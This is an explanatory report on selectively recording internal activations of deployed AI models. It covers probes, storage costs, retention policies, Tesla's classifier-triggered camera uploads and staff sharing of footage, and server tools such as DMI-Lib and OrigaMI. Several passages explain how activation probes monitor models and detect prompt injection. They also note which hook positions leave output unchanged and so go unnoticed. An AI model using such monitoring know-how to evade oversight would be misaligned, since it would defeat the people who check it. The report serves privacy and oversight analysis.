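# Selective logging of internal activations in deployed AI systems: consent, privacy and integrity

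## Internal activations and what it takes to record some of them

Selective logging of internal activations means recording some of the numbers that an AI model computes while it handles a request, under a rule that the model's operator sets. The operator is whoever runs the model, usually a company that sells access to it. Operators have long logged what people ask and what the model answers. Activations take up far more space than this text and people can't read them directly, but a suitable program can sometimes extract information from them that the answer didn't mention.

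Public arguments about logging have mostly concerned stored text. There is less evidence about scores computed from activations, and the evidence about raw activations comes mainly from research rather than from services with customers. Findings about stored text may therefore not apply to stored activations, and vice versa.

### How a transformer produces activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words a few characters long. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) in a table. The length of that list is called the model's width. Llama 3.1 70B, a large model whose weights anyone can download, has a width of 8,192.

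The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in that model. Each layer has two parts. The attention part draws in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can take up whether the passage has been about rivers or loans. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a correction and adds it on. If *h* is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

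*a* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h′* = *a* + MLP(*a*)

and *h′* enters the next layer. This running total, the vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to, is the residual stream. After the last layer the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

Every number the model computes along the way is an activation. That includes the residual stream, the corrections before the model adds them, and the "keys" and "values", which are vectors that attention computes for each token and uses again when processing later tokens. Keys and values for earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so servers store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Attention can draw on all earlier tokens, so the vector at the thousandth token can depend on all thousand. One stored vector may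 therefore carry traces of a whole conversation.

To record an activation, an engineer places a hook, a point in the computation where the program copies a value and then continues. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, put hooks at three places in each layer they selected: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream as it leaves the layer. A description such as "the activations of layer 40" is therefore incomplete unless it also names the place within the layer. Engineers can also use this kind of access to change activations. Desai and colleagues shifted the model's answers by adding a chosen vector to the attention output in the same layers, a technique called steering.

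A probe makes the copied numbers useful. It is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for some property. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The engineer finds the weights *w* and the offset *b* by fitting them to labelled examples, such as conversations about making weapons and conversations about cooking. At a width of 8,192, the probe has 8,193 parameters, compared with tens of billions in the model, so it takes very little computation to run.

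Operators have to find out by experiment where to attach a hook. *SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025) compared cases in which a model's written reasoning disclosed private details with cases in which it did not, and counted the activation values in each layer that differed strongly between the two groups. In all three models examined, there were few such values in the early layers and many in the upper third, with the peak shortly before the end (around layers 49 to 51 in QwQ-32B). An operator interested only in that property could hook just a few layers.

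### Why an operator would want internal states

In discussions of safety, misuse is the most common reason given for recording activations. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists the uses engineers have found for internal states, with monitoring prominent among them. Probes can identify high-stakes conversations with far less computation than a second language model reading every exchange, and some detectors of hallucination (fluent statements with no basis in fact) track how the vectors change from layer to layer.

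This kind of monitoring does not require an archive, since a server can compute the score and discard the activations. The argument for keeping some data is that it can reveal patterns over time. OpenAI argues in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions, as when someone repeatedly tests the safeguards or spreads the work over many accounts. OpenAI was writing about customers' prompts and responses, but a series of stored scores could serve the same purpose.

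Stored activations can also help in investigating incidents. If a model with access to a customer's files deletes half of them, the transcript shows what it did, and stored activations would let an investigator apply a probe developed after the incident. The stored text would also allow this, provided that the operator can still run the same model over it. Investigators therefore need raw activations mainly where the operator cannot keep the text or expects to lose the model. Debugging can also be done without recording real users. The comparison by Batra and colleagues, for example, used a test set to locate a privacy fault in particular layers.

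Research requires a large volume of activations. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, reports in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* that it collected activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. It collected them to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into components that people can often interpret. Tens of millions of tokens are enough for smaller models. Goodfire, too, used a prepared dataset.

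The last reason is to make the server faster, which is unrelated to safety. A server answers faster if a small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens and the large model only checks them. Yu and colleagues point to work that trains such draft models on the large model's exported internal states. An archive that an operator built to catch misuse would also work well as this training data, and the files would look the same for either purpose.

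### What it costs to keep them

The storage needed for a full record follows from one multiplication:

bytes = tokens × vector width × layers × bytes per number

In a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 2 bytes per number, one token takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes. Desai and colleagues calculate that the same model would need 1.97 gigabytes for a sequence of 1,500 tokens, or about 5.9 gigabytes with all three hooks in every layer. Yu and colleagues tested their software on ShareGPT, a collection of real chats in which the average prompt had 211 tokens and the average answer 549. At those lengths, one question and its reply would take about a gigabyte.

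English text needs about four bytes per token. For a service that handles a billion tokens a day, the options compare as follows.

| What the operator keeps | Bytes per token | Per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One probe score | 2 | 2 gigabytes |
| The text | about 4 | about 4 gigabytes |
| Residual stream, one layer | 16,384 | 16 terabytes |
| Residual stream, all 80 layers | 1,310,720 | 1.3 petabytes |
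| Three hooks in all 80 layers | 3,932,160 | 3.9 petabytes |

The largest companies process far more than a billion tokens a day. *Google pokazał swoją potęgę* (2026), a May article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reports Google's figure of more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, which is over 100 trillion a day. If a model of the size above handled them all, a full record of one day's activations would take up about 140 exabytes, and the text would take up less than half a petabyte.

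Actual captures are smaller because the people who run them save only some of the activations. Goodfire kept a single layer, and its 3 billion tokens took about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), a study of how internal states change while a model works through a problem, used about 3 terabytes of stored data, mostly activations. Saving them slowed generation substantially, and the runs took weeks to months. Software designed for live servers has greatly reduced the time that saving activations adds.

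Batra and colleagues suggest that an operator can shrink the record by capturing fewer layers, storing averages instead of full sequences, lowering numerical precision, or switching capture off when nobody needs it. *Cache the Encoder Within* (2026), which is about reusing stored vectors to save computation, reports that one layer of the small model Qwen3-8B takes 8 kibibytes per token at 16 bits per number and 2.25 kibibytes at 4 bits. The same model's full key-value cache takes 144 kibibytes per token. Another method is to store a few vectors and recompute the others when someone needs them. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) describes a scheme for speeding up repeated prompts that keeps vectors at only some layers and for one token in sixteen. It needs between 51 and 55 times less space than storing the input of every layer concerned.

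Cost is therefore the first reason to log selectively, but it protects users only weakly. One layer of the large model, stored at 4 bits per value, takes up about 4.6 kilobytes per token, or 4.6 terabytes for a billion tokens. That is more than a thousand times the size of the text, but a company that runs large models can easily afford to store it.

### Text, scores, activations and commitments

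Raw activations are the most flexible record an operator can keep, because anyone who has them can run new analyses on them later. They also take up the most storage, and they are hard to interpret without the model that produced them.

A score computed from activations takes almost no space, but it measures only what its probe was built to detect. If the probe was wrong, the score can't be checked or corrected, because nobody can recover the original vector from it. Activations can also be reduced to words. Desai and colleagues' software passes each captured vector through the model's own output step and saves only the few tokens the model ranked highest at that layer. This record is also small, but some of its words may reflect the user's own subject matter.

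Text is compact and readable, and an operator who has the exact tokens and the same model can run them through it again to recompute the activations, a procedure called replay. A company that deletes the activations but keeps the conversation therefore loses very little information. If it instead deletes the conversation and keeps the activations, it may still hold more information about the conversation than its customers suppose.

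The smallest useful record is a commitment, a short value computed from a piece of data and published so that later changes to the data can be detected. Thirty-two bytes are enough for a file of any length. A commitment does not contain the data, so it helps only if someone has kept the data or can reproduce it.

Of these, text and scores are the best documented in commercial services. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier outputs, and the company keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default. The same guide states that the company may also store raw internal state, in the form of encrypted key and value vectors, on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same opening text twice. OpenAI's guide to this prompt cache states that it holds "not the tokens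 themselves". The cache is not meant for inspection, but it shows that keeping activations from customers' requests is already routine.

### Five choices that define a scheme

The answers to five questions define any selective logging scheme. Answering them for a scheme that logs text and one that logs activations lets us compare the two, even though they look different.

1. What is the trigger, the condition that decides whether the system records a given interaction or internal state?
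2. What does the system record when the trigger fires?
3. Where does the record go, and how long does it stay there?
4. Who may change the trigger?
5. Whom does the operator tell, and whom does it ask?

The trigger for recording can be a random draw, a customer's account number, a phrase in the prompt, or a probe score above some threshold. If it depends on content, a program has to examine every conversation to keep a few, so even a small archive can involve scrutiny of many people. The power to change the trigger deserves as much attention as the trigger itself, because the model runs on the operator's servers and the operator can select new layers or accounts by changing settings there, without changing anything on the user's device.

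OpenAI's "Safety Retention" provision shows how the questions apply to text. It applies to customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which OpenAI promises not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request. A classifier that detects a possible violation of OpenAI's policies triggers retention of the customer's content, which staff may then read. OpenAI decides which models and customers the provision covers, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and notifies the affected customer in writing beforehand. Notifying a customer is not the same as asking for consent, and the notice goes to the business that signed the contract, which may be several steps removed from the person typing.

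### Disclosure, consent and integrity

Recorded activations may reveal what users said. Recent research has challenged the long-held assumption that key and value vectors are hard to turn back into text, according to documentation from Tinfoil, which sells private AI hosting. Experiments are needed to establish how well such inversion works and from which layers. Caches can leak information without inversion. OpenAI advises developers to give each of their customers a separate cache key, because otherwise one customer could submit guesses at another's prompt and learn from a cache hit that the text had been submitted before. A stored score meaning "probably about self-harm" also discloses something serious, even if none of the conversation's text is kept.

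Users may not have agreed to have activations recorded. Companies' promises about data usually cover prompts and responses, and an activation is, on a literal reading, neither. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, has considered whether key-value caches that a provider keeps automatically count as retention under a zero data retention (ZDR) promise. It starts from the premise that developers who ask for caching know about the storage, whereas automatic caching happens out of sight. On OpenAI models that offer both retention options, a cache can last up to 24 hours for ordinary organisations and at most an hour for those with ZDR. Both caches are kept for speed, which most customers would probably accept. It is much less clear that accepting a cache means accepting a probe archive made from the same kind of numbers.

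Someone may alter the record, omit parts of it, or start recording in secret. A reader may notice something odd in a forged transcript, but an altered file of activations looks like any other, and detecting the change requires a replay or an earlier commitment. Omissions can be innocent. The software of Yu and colleagues has a mode that skips some requests when the connection out of the graphics processor is overloaded, and an outsider can't tell such a gap from a deletion. Secret recording is the hardest to notice. When the same researchers compared a small model's output with and without hooks, it was identical to the last bit for most hook positions, so a user couldn't detect recording at those positions by studying the answers.

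## Tesla's use of a network's intermediate results to decide what cars upload

Tesla has patented a way for cars to use a score computed from a neural network's activations to decide which camera images to upload. The driver-assistance software in a Tesla runs camera images through a neural network to find lanes, vehicles and obstacles. In the patented design, a small classifier takes an intermediate result of that network as input, meaning the output of any layer before the last. If the classifier's score is high enough, the car sends the image to Tesla. The company therefore receives mainly camera footage rather than activations.

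*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025) describes the design. Andrej Karpathy, the inventor, was Tesla's head of AI when he spoke publicly about the company's data collection in 2020 and 2021. Tesla first applied for a patent in September 2018, and the European Patent Office granted one in May 2025. In the US, the claims were still under rejection in April 2026, in the seventh round of examination, according to a copy of the examiner's decision (Prosecution Insights, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*). The examiner considered the idea an obvious combination of two older patents. Neither decision shows whether Tesla's cars work this way, since a company can patent a method without using it.

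### How engineers would make a trigger

Suppose the driving network is bad at recognising tunnel exits. Engineers need many pictures of tunnel exits to improve it, and Tesla's customers pass such exits every day. Karpathy proposes finding those pictures with a classifier that needs far fewer training examples than the network does.

1. Engineers collect and label a small set of images, perhaps a hundred or a thousand, some with a tunnel exit and some without.
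2. They run the images through a copy of the network that the cars use, and take the output of a chosen layer, such as the second to last.
3. They train a classifier on those outputs to give tunnel exits a high score. It can be a small neural network or a support vector machine, a standard method that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples.
4. They set a threshold. In Karpathy's example scores run from −1 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so an image that scores 0.7 counts as a probable tunnel exit. A second threshold at −0.5 can pick out clear counterexamples, which are also useful for training.

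In its simplest form, the classifier is the same kind of probe used on language models, with 1,024 weights if the layer outputs 1,024 numbers.

The classifier reads an intermediate layer because the last layer has already discarded information. In Karpathy's example, a network's final output has 32 numbers, while the layer before it has 64 and carries more information about the scene. The best layer depends on the target, so engineers can train classifiers on different layers, compare their accuracy on held-out test images, and choose a smaller vector if its classifier is accurate enough.

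This arrangement also takes little extra computation, because the car already computes the intermediate result for driving. One car might store 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time, swapping them on a schedule or based on the car's location. For instance, a car approaching a known tunnel could switch on the tunnel classifier.

### Delivery, conditions and overrides

Tesla would send each classifier to the cars over Wi-Fi or a mobile network as a small file, separate from the driving software, and leave the main network unchanged. In Karpathy's example, the fleet could begin gathering pictures of cobblestone roads within minutes of such an update, with little or no effect on the driver. But a classifier's weights depend on the network used in its training, so when Tesla installs a new driving network, it may have to replace the old classifiers.

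Each classifier comes with further conditions. Some determine whether the car computes a score at all, based on the time of day, the weather, the type of road, a sharp turn of the wheel, or whether the driver has recently switched off an automated feature. Others apply after the score is computed. For example, the car might keep only the highest-scoring image from one place in the last ten minutes, or collect at most one image every half hour and none in the first 20 minutes of a drive. Engineers can combine conditions with "and" and "or". The conditions Karpathy lists serve to find useful pictures and avoid duplicates, and none of them excludes a scene because it is private.

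Tesla can also collect images that score below the threshold. If several cars send images of an obstruction on the same slip road, the server can instruct other cars nearby to run the same classifier. It can also order every car within a set distance to upload images regardless of their scores, so an owner's car may upload footage simply because of where it is. Karpathy's reason is that a classifier trained on few examples may miss an object from an awkward angle, and those images would improve the network most.

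All of this works while a person is driving with the automated features off. The network still analyses the images, and the classifiers still run on its intermediate results. The patent describes no step for notifying the owner that the car has received a new classifier or uploaded an image.

### What leaves the car

The car transmits images or other sensor data, usually with details about the capture. Karpathy lists the classifier's score, location, time, speed, steering angle, braking, and identifiers for the network and the classifier. He does not list the intermediate result itself.

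| Kind of data | In the car | Sent to Tesla under the patent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data, mainly images | Input to the driving network | Yes, when the trigger fires or the server orders it |
| Classifier score | Compared with a threshold | Optionally, with the image |
| Intermediate result | Read by the classifier | Not listed |

Storage is probably not why Tesla leaves activations out of these uploads, though it is the main obstacle to logging them in language models. A vector of 1,024 numbers at two bytes each takes about 2 kilobytes, far less than a typical camera image. Tesla's engineers need images because people can label them and any later network can train on them.

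Leaving the intermediate results out of the upload also does little to protect anyone's privacy. A picture of a street shows more than a vector computed from it, and Tesla could recompute the vector because it would have the image and the identifier of the network that processed it. The recomputed vector would be exact only if the upload preserved the network's input exactly, and Karpathy allows for compression.

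People may look at the pictures after upload. Karpathy expects that some images sent by a tire classifier will contain no tire, and suggests that staff quickly review and discard them. When the classifier is wrong, an employee may therefore see a stranger's street in an image that serves no purpose.

The patent has two sentences about consent. Location and other identifying information "may be anonymized", and the techniques "may require affirmative user consent". The claims, which define what the patent legally covers, require neither anonymization nor consent.

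### What Tesla has described running

Tesla has publicly confirmed that it collects data with remote triggers, but its statements don't establish that those triggers read intermediate results. At a 2019 investor event, Elon Musk said the network was watching and learning both when the Autopilot driver-assistance system was on and when it was off, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019).

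*How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production* (phucnsp, 2020), a blogger's notes on a 2020 talk by Karpathy, describes how engineers train an approximate detector offline and ship it to the fleet to find more images of the kind the network gets wrong. They label the images the cars send back, retrain the network and repeat. According to the notes, this process had raised accuracy from about 40% to 99%. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, another account of the talk, reports that the process collected tens of thousands of new examples of stop signs.

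By June 2021 the fleet was running 221 triggers, all written by hand, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, a summary of Karpathy's talk at a computer vision conference. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) gives the number as "more than 200" and says Tesla took four months to develop them. Some triggers fired when two cameras disagreed, or when a camera disagreed with the radar. Others detected situations likely to cause trouble, such as entering a tunnel or meeting a car with something on its roof.

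Tesla combined the triggers with what it calls shadow mode. It installed a new network in customers' cars, ran it without letting it control anything, and compared its output with the older network's output, the radar data and the driver's actions. After seven rounds of collecting and retraining, the company had a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects. They took up 1.5 petabytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes per video. When an audience member asked whether software could write the triggers, Karpathy replied that this would be very hard, because a person first has to realise that tunnels are a problem.

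As in the patent, the detectors in these accounts are small, and engineers train them elsewhere before cars run them on the road. But some of the triggers may not need a network's intermediate results. A trigger for disagreement between camera and radar needs only the final outputs of the two systems, and software could find tunnels from a map. The "approximate detector" of the 2020 talk is the closest match to the patent, but the accounts of the talk don't specify its input. The accounts are also at least five years old, and Tesla may have changed its methods since.

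### Employees who saw the footage

Since 2016 Tesla has employed hundreds of people to label images from its cars, first in Africa and later in the United States, according to F&I and Showroom's summary of a Reuters investigation. The investigation, *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin, 2023), found that groups of employees privately shared customers' recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Nine former employees described the practice.

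According to Fortune (2023), one former Tesla employee described seeing into people's garages, and one video apparently showed a naked man walking up to a car. Another video, from 2021, showed a Tesla driving at high speed in a residential area and hitting a child on a bicycle. Autobody News' *Tesla Employees Shared Invasive Videos from Customers' Cars* reports that recordings of crashes and road rage circulated at the San Mateo office through private one-to-one chats.

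The evidence that Tesla employees shared customers' recordings comes from former employees' testimony. Silicon UK's *Tesla Staff Shared Sensitive Customer Images* recounts that Reuters contacted more than 300 former employees and that more than a dozen answered, all anonymously. F&I and Showroom notes that the reporters never obtained the recordings and couldn't establish how many people took part or whether the practice had stopped. Some former employees said they had seen recordings shared only for work, for instance to ask a colleague for help. Nine people described the same habit, so it is hard to doubt that it existed, but their accounts don't establish how common it was. It is also unknown whether a trigger had selected any of these recordings. The risk would be the same either way, because a trigger controls what reaches the company and doesn't affect what employees do with it afterwards.

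### Owners and bystanders

Tesla's customer privacy notice promised at the time that camera recordings "remain anonymous and are not linked to you or your vehicle". Kowatek's *Tesla workers shared images from car cameras, including “scenes of intimacy”*, a repost of coverage of the investigation, contrasts this promise with a former employee's account that the software used at work could show where a recording was made, and so potentially where the owner lived. The location data that the patent lists would also make this possible. David Choffnes, who directs a cybersecurity and privacy laboratory at Northeastern University, called the workers' sharing of images "morally reprehensible".

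Tesla did not immediately reply to Fortune's request for comment. Senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote to ask Tesla whether its executives had known about the sharing, for how long, and why the company's safeguards had failed. *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations* (Mollman, 2023) reports that an owner filed a proposed class action the day after the Reuters report. According to Tesmanian, a site for Tesla enthusiasts, Tesla's lawyers responded that the owner, Henry Yeh, had not alleged that the company improperly collected or shared data about his own car.

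No court has ruled on that argument in Yeh's case. Yeh had accepted an arbitration clause when he bought his Model Y online in 2021, and later in 2023 Magistrate Judge Joseph Spero sent the dispute to a private arbitrator. Spero paused the lawsuit without considering its merits, according to a Reuters story carried by XM. For the time being, the clause also spared Tesla a class action by other owners. European law has a separate rule for companies that read data from a customer's own device, and that rule doesn't depend on a sales contract.

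Passers-by have no contract with Tesla, and Karpathy's remark about consent concerns the "user", which doesn't include them. A pedestrian or cyclist can still trigger an upload, since one of the patent's example classifiers looks for bikes on the road. Removing the owner's name from the file doesn't protect the cyclist, whose face may be recorded along with the place and time. The child in the crash video had no privacy notice to read and no setting to change. *Tesla Privacy Lawsuit Sent to Arbitration* reports that Yeh's amended complaint included his infant son, alleging a "substantial risk" that the car had recorded them both in Sentry mode, which uses the cameras to watch the surroundings of a parked car. Electrek notes that Tesla's camera features had already faced problems over surveillance that could break privacy laws in some jurisdictions.

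Karpathy's talks are good evidence that a company can remotely change what roughly a million privately owned cars record and get the matching footage back. To find out whether Tesla used activations to select that footage, an outsider would need a trigger file from a car or a clear statement from Tesla about what its triggers take as input. Neither would show what each owner had agreed to when the file arrived.

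## Choosing layers and requests inside a language model server with DMI-Lib

A server that runs a language model can store the model's intermediate results, whereas Tesla's patented design uploads pictures. DMI-Lib, which Yu and colleagues at the University of Maryland released in May 2026, does this while the server keeps answering requests. It lets an operator choose which layers to copy and which requests to prioritise, and at moderate loads it slows the model by only a few per cent. Yu and colleagues tested it on old chats and synthetic prompts, so their results don't show that any company uses it on customers' requests.

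### Why ordinary hooks slow a server

A server handles many users at once. At each step, it gathers tokens from all the open requests and runs them through the model as one batch. A graphics processor (GPU) does the heavy arithmetic, and an ordinary processor (CPU) directs it. Sending the GPU its instructions one at a time is slow, so servers record the whole sequence once and replay it at every step without involving the CPU. Nvidia, which makes most of these GPUs, calls this recording a CUDA graph.

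PyTorch, the library developers use to write most of these models, has its own hooks. They are Python functions that the CPU has to run each time the computation reaches the chosen place, so the server can't use the replay and falls back on a slower method. Copying causes a second delay, because the model often has to wait while a vector moves from the GPU's memory to the CPU's.

Yu and colleagues measured the two delays on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. PyTorch hooks more than doubled the time for a step, both when the model read a prompt and when it wrote an answer. DMI-Lib added 1.4% to the time for reading and 5.1% to the time for writing. When the researchers removed DMI-Lib's buffer on the GPU, so that its hooks worked much like PyTorch's, those figures rose to 21.6% and 63.7%. Nearly all of the increase came from slower computation, so losing the replay caused more delay than the copying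 did.

### One activation's route to the database

Suppose a user asks about a tax return, and the operator has placed a hook on the residual stream at layer 20.

1. When the computation reaches the hook, the GPU copies the vector into a reserved part of its own memory and carries on. This part is a ring buffer, a block of fixed size that the program fills from beginning to end and then reuses. The copying instruction belongs to the recorded graph, so the replay still works.
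2. The GPU adds a 64-byte note to a second ring buffer, giving the position and length of the copy.
3. A program on the CPU checks constantly for new notes. When enough copies are ready, it fetches them together over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the machine.
4. The program labels each copy with the request's identifier, the range of tokens and the name of the hook. It then cuts the batch up so that each request has its own piece.
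5. It writes the pieces to ClickHouse, an open-source database, where the operator can search them.

If the model is spread over several GPUs, each GPU has its own buffers and labels its own share of the activations, and the operator joins the shares afterwards.

The labels make it possible to link activations to a person. A service normally keeps a record of which account sent each request, so anyone who can read both that record and the labeled activations can look up the activations from a particular person's question about tax.

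### Choosing layers before a run

The first level of selection is hook filtering. Before a run begins, the operator names the hooks to enable, such as only those on the attention parts or only those on the MLPs. A disabled hook passes its input along unchanged and adds no copying instruction to the recorded graph.

Capturing only the selected activations is better for privacy than capturing everything and deleting most of it, because the unselected activations never enter the buffer. However, the operator can still capture other layers by building a new graph that includes them.

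An operator who keeps the output of a broad selection may also be storing the conversation itself. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by DMI-Lib's developers, the "vllm-full" preset captures the residual stream, the queries, keys and values of attention, the inputs and outputs of the MLPs, and the token IDs. Token IDs represent the text as numbers, and anyone with the model's public vocabulary can turn them back into words.

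An operator who already captures activations can start keeping them with little extra work. In the example for new users on the project's GitHub page, *DMI*, the software captures activations, moves them to the CPU's memory and discards them. To keep them, the operator changes one setting from true to false and supplies a database.

### Choosing requests under load

When the hooks produce activations faster than the PCIe link can transfer them, the buffer fills up, and the operator's runtime policy determines what happens next.

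When space for the record runs short, DMI-Lib's default "completeness" policy makes the model wait until there is room. The record has no gaps, but everyone's answers arrive later. The "best-effort" policy lets the server keep answering everyone but leaves some requests out of the record. One version, "drop-recent", leaves out the newest requests first, since the older ones will probably finish soon and give complete records. In the other, "keep-by-pattern", the operator writes a rule about the content or identifier of a request, and DMI-Lib first leaves out requests that don't match it.

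Before each step, a program on the CPU writes a list of the requests to keep. The GPU reads the list and copies only those. The list can change at every step without a new graph, so selecting requests at run time is much easier than selecting layers.

As an example of a pattern, Yu and colleagues give prompts that start with a particular prefix. A business that builds a chatbot usually puts the same hidden instructions in front of every user's message. If a fertility clinic's instructions begin with the clinic's name, a rule for that prefix would prioritise messages from everyone who writes to the clinic. A rule about content could match the name of a drug or a politician. The operator could also follow a single customer by supplying the identifiers of that customer's requests.

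Keep-by-pattern prioritizes matching requests but doesn't exclude the others. While the link has spare capacity, DMI-Lib records every request that passes through the enabled hooks. The clinic rule would therefore record all users when traffic is light and mostly the clinic's users when it is heavy. An operator who wanted only the clinic's activations could use the labels to delete the others afterwards. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Deep Model Inspection*, a short conference poster by Yu, Xiong and colleagues, also mentions filters for individual tokens, which their longer paper doesn't describe.

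Such an archive is also a skewed sample. If the rule favoured requests about a drug, an investigator who used the archive to estimate how often users ask about that drug would get too high a figure. To correct the estimate, the investigator would need to know the rule and the hours when it was in effect.

### What the tests found

The main tests used three models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, on an Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. For the offline tests, the researchers drew 500 requests from two collections of real chats, ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, and ran them in batches. For the online tests, they sent requests to a live server at random times, at average rates from 1 to 256 per second.

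The DMI-Lib paper compares the library with several other tools. NNsight is a library for inspecting models, and *NNsight and NDIF* describes a companion service that lets researchers inspect models hosted elsewhere. vLLM-Hook is IBM's plug-in for vLLM, a widely used open-source server. TensorRT-LLM is Nvidia's serving software, with a debugging mode that can output internal values.

| Test | Tool | Slowdown compared with no capture |
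|---|---|---|
| Offline, seven hooks per layer | DMI-Lib | 0.4–6.8% |
| | PyTorch hooks | 34.0–59.8% |
| | NNsight | 54.1–71.2% |
| Online, every layer's hidden states | DMI-Lib | about 6% on average at moderate load |
| | TensorRT-LLM, debugging mode | about 2 times as long per token at low load |
| | vLLM-Hook | 5–8 times as long per token at 1 request per second |
| Prompts only, all 325 hooks | DMI-Lib | 575–726% |
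| | PyTorch hooks | 807% |

With DMI-Lib capturing activations from Llama-3.1-8B online, the time for each new token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds, a slowdown users would hardly notice. The delay with vLLM-Hook would be noticeable, as the wait for the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds without capture to 152–252 milliseconds.

The last two rows of the table show the result of trying to keep everything. The 325 hooks included attention patterns, which hold a number for every pair of tokens, so their size grows with the square of the text's length. The link could not carry the data fast enough, and the run took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. A larger buffer only delayed the problem. In another overload test, dropping some requests from the record cut the overhead from 692% to 56%, which is still far too high for most services. Some selection is therefore unavoidable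 in a busy server. This gives the operator a technical reason to have a selection rule, but it doesn't explain why the rule favours one group of users over another.

The low figures are credible for the conditions tested, but those conditions were favourable. DMI-Lib's developers ran the tests themselves, and in the main comparisons they kept the database in memory. In a separate test, writing to disk made a run 4.9% longer than using no database. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the leading companies' models are probably many times larger. The slowdown also depends on the workload. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* reports that DMI-Lib slowed prompt reading by 14% on an older A100 GPU when requests came one at a time.

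The comparison with vLLM-Hook is also out of date, because Yu and colleagues tested an early version that could not replay CUDA graphs. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a new version that keeps the graphs and, they report, slows answer generation only slightly.

### Hooks that change the answer

GPU software often merges neighbouring operations and keeps the values between them at high precision. A hook between two such operations forces the GPU to write the value to memory, usually rounded to 16 bits, before it continues. This rounding can slightly change later values and occasionally the model's next word.

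In tests on Qwen3-0.6B with 16-bit numbers, hooks on the queries and keys changed the model's numerical output. Attention compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to decide which of them matter. Hooks on the values, the attention output, the MLP and the final scores for each word left the output identical to the last bit. With 32-bit numbers, every hook that DMI-Lib could reach left the output identical.

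In principle, someone could detect a hook on the queries or keys by comparing the server's output with that of a copy without hooks. A customer of a closed service has no such copy, though an outside auditor with access to the model might. An operator who wanted to avoid detection could record the values or the MLP output instead.

DMI-Lib can't read attention scores in a server that uses FlashAttention, a fast method that computes the scores in small pieces and never writes them to main memory. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) modifies FlashAttention to also export the scores above a chosen threshold.

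### Capture for a single request

Newer tools let an operator choose internal signals separately for each request. OrigaMI treats each probe or steering method as a small app inside the server, and the server switches apps on and off for individual requests without a restart. Blum and colleagues measured no slowdown from apps that were installed but inactive. An operator could therefore leave a capture app installed for months and switch it on for one customer, and the other customers could not detect it from their response times.

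An app can also act on what it reads. In one of Blum and colleagues' examples, the app compares the hidden state at layer 12 with a stored vector and, if they are similar enough, intervenes in layers 15 to 23 to push the model towards a refusal. An app could use the same kind of condition to start a recording.

With vLLM-Hook, the operator selects which activations to record in a short configuration file. An example by Ko and colleagues for detecting prompt injection, or hostile instructions hidden in text that the model reads, lists 41 attention heads in an IBM model. Heads are the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part. The selection is unusually narrow, covering only the last token's query in each listed head. An auditor who received such files would know what the operator had requested, but not whether the server had used them.

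vLLM itself can now save activations without a plug-in. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that its developers added the feature mainly to help train the small draft models that speed up a server. The operator lists the layers in the command that starts the server, and the server writes one file per request. The reply to the request includes the file's location. In his description, the feature covers the prompt but not the tokens the model writes in response. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, each file contains the token IDs next to the activations. As with the "vllm-full" preset, someone who obtained the file could read the prompt directly and would not need an inversion method.

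### Goodfire's harvest from a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire had an easier problem when it collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, because it had chosen all the text in advance and the model didn't have to generate any. Processing existing text is fast because the model can handle many tokens at once, and CUDA graphs mostly help with generation. Goodfire's engineers therefore didn't use CUDA graphs when they modified SGLang, another open-source server.

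Kimi K2 ran on eight GPUs, each holding a slice of the model, so a hook in the wrong place would have captured only part of a vector. The engineers copied the residual stream just after the MLP's contribution, where the GPUs had already combined their results. As in DMI-Lib, the copies went to a buffer on the GPU, then to the CPU's memory and then to disk. One eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such machines needed about six hours for the 3 billion tokens. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware.

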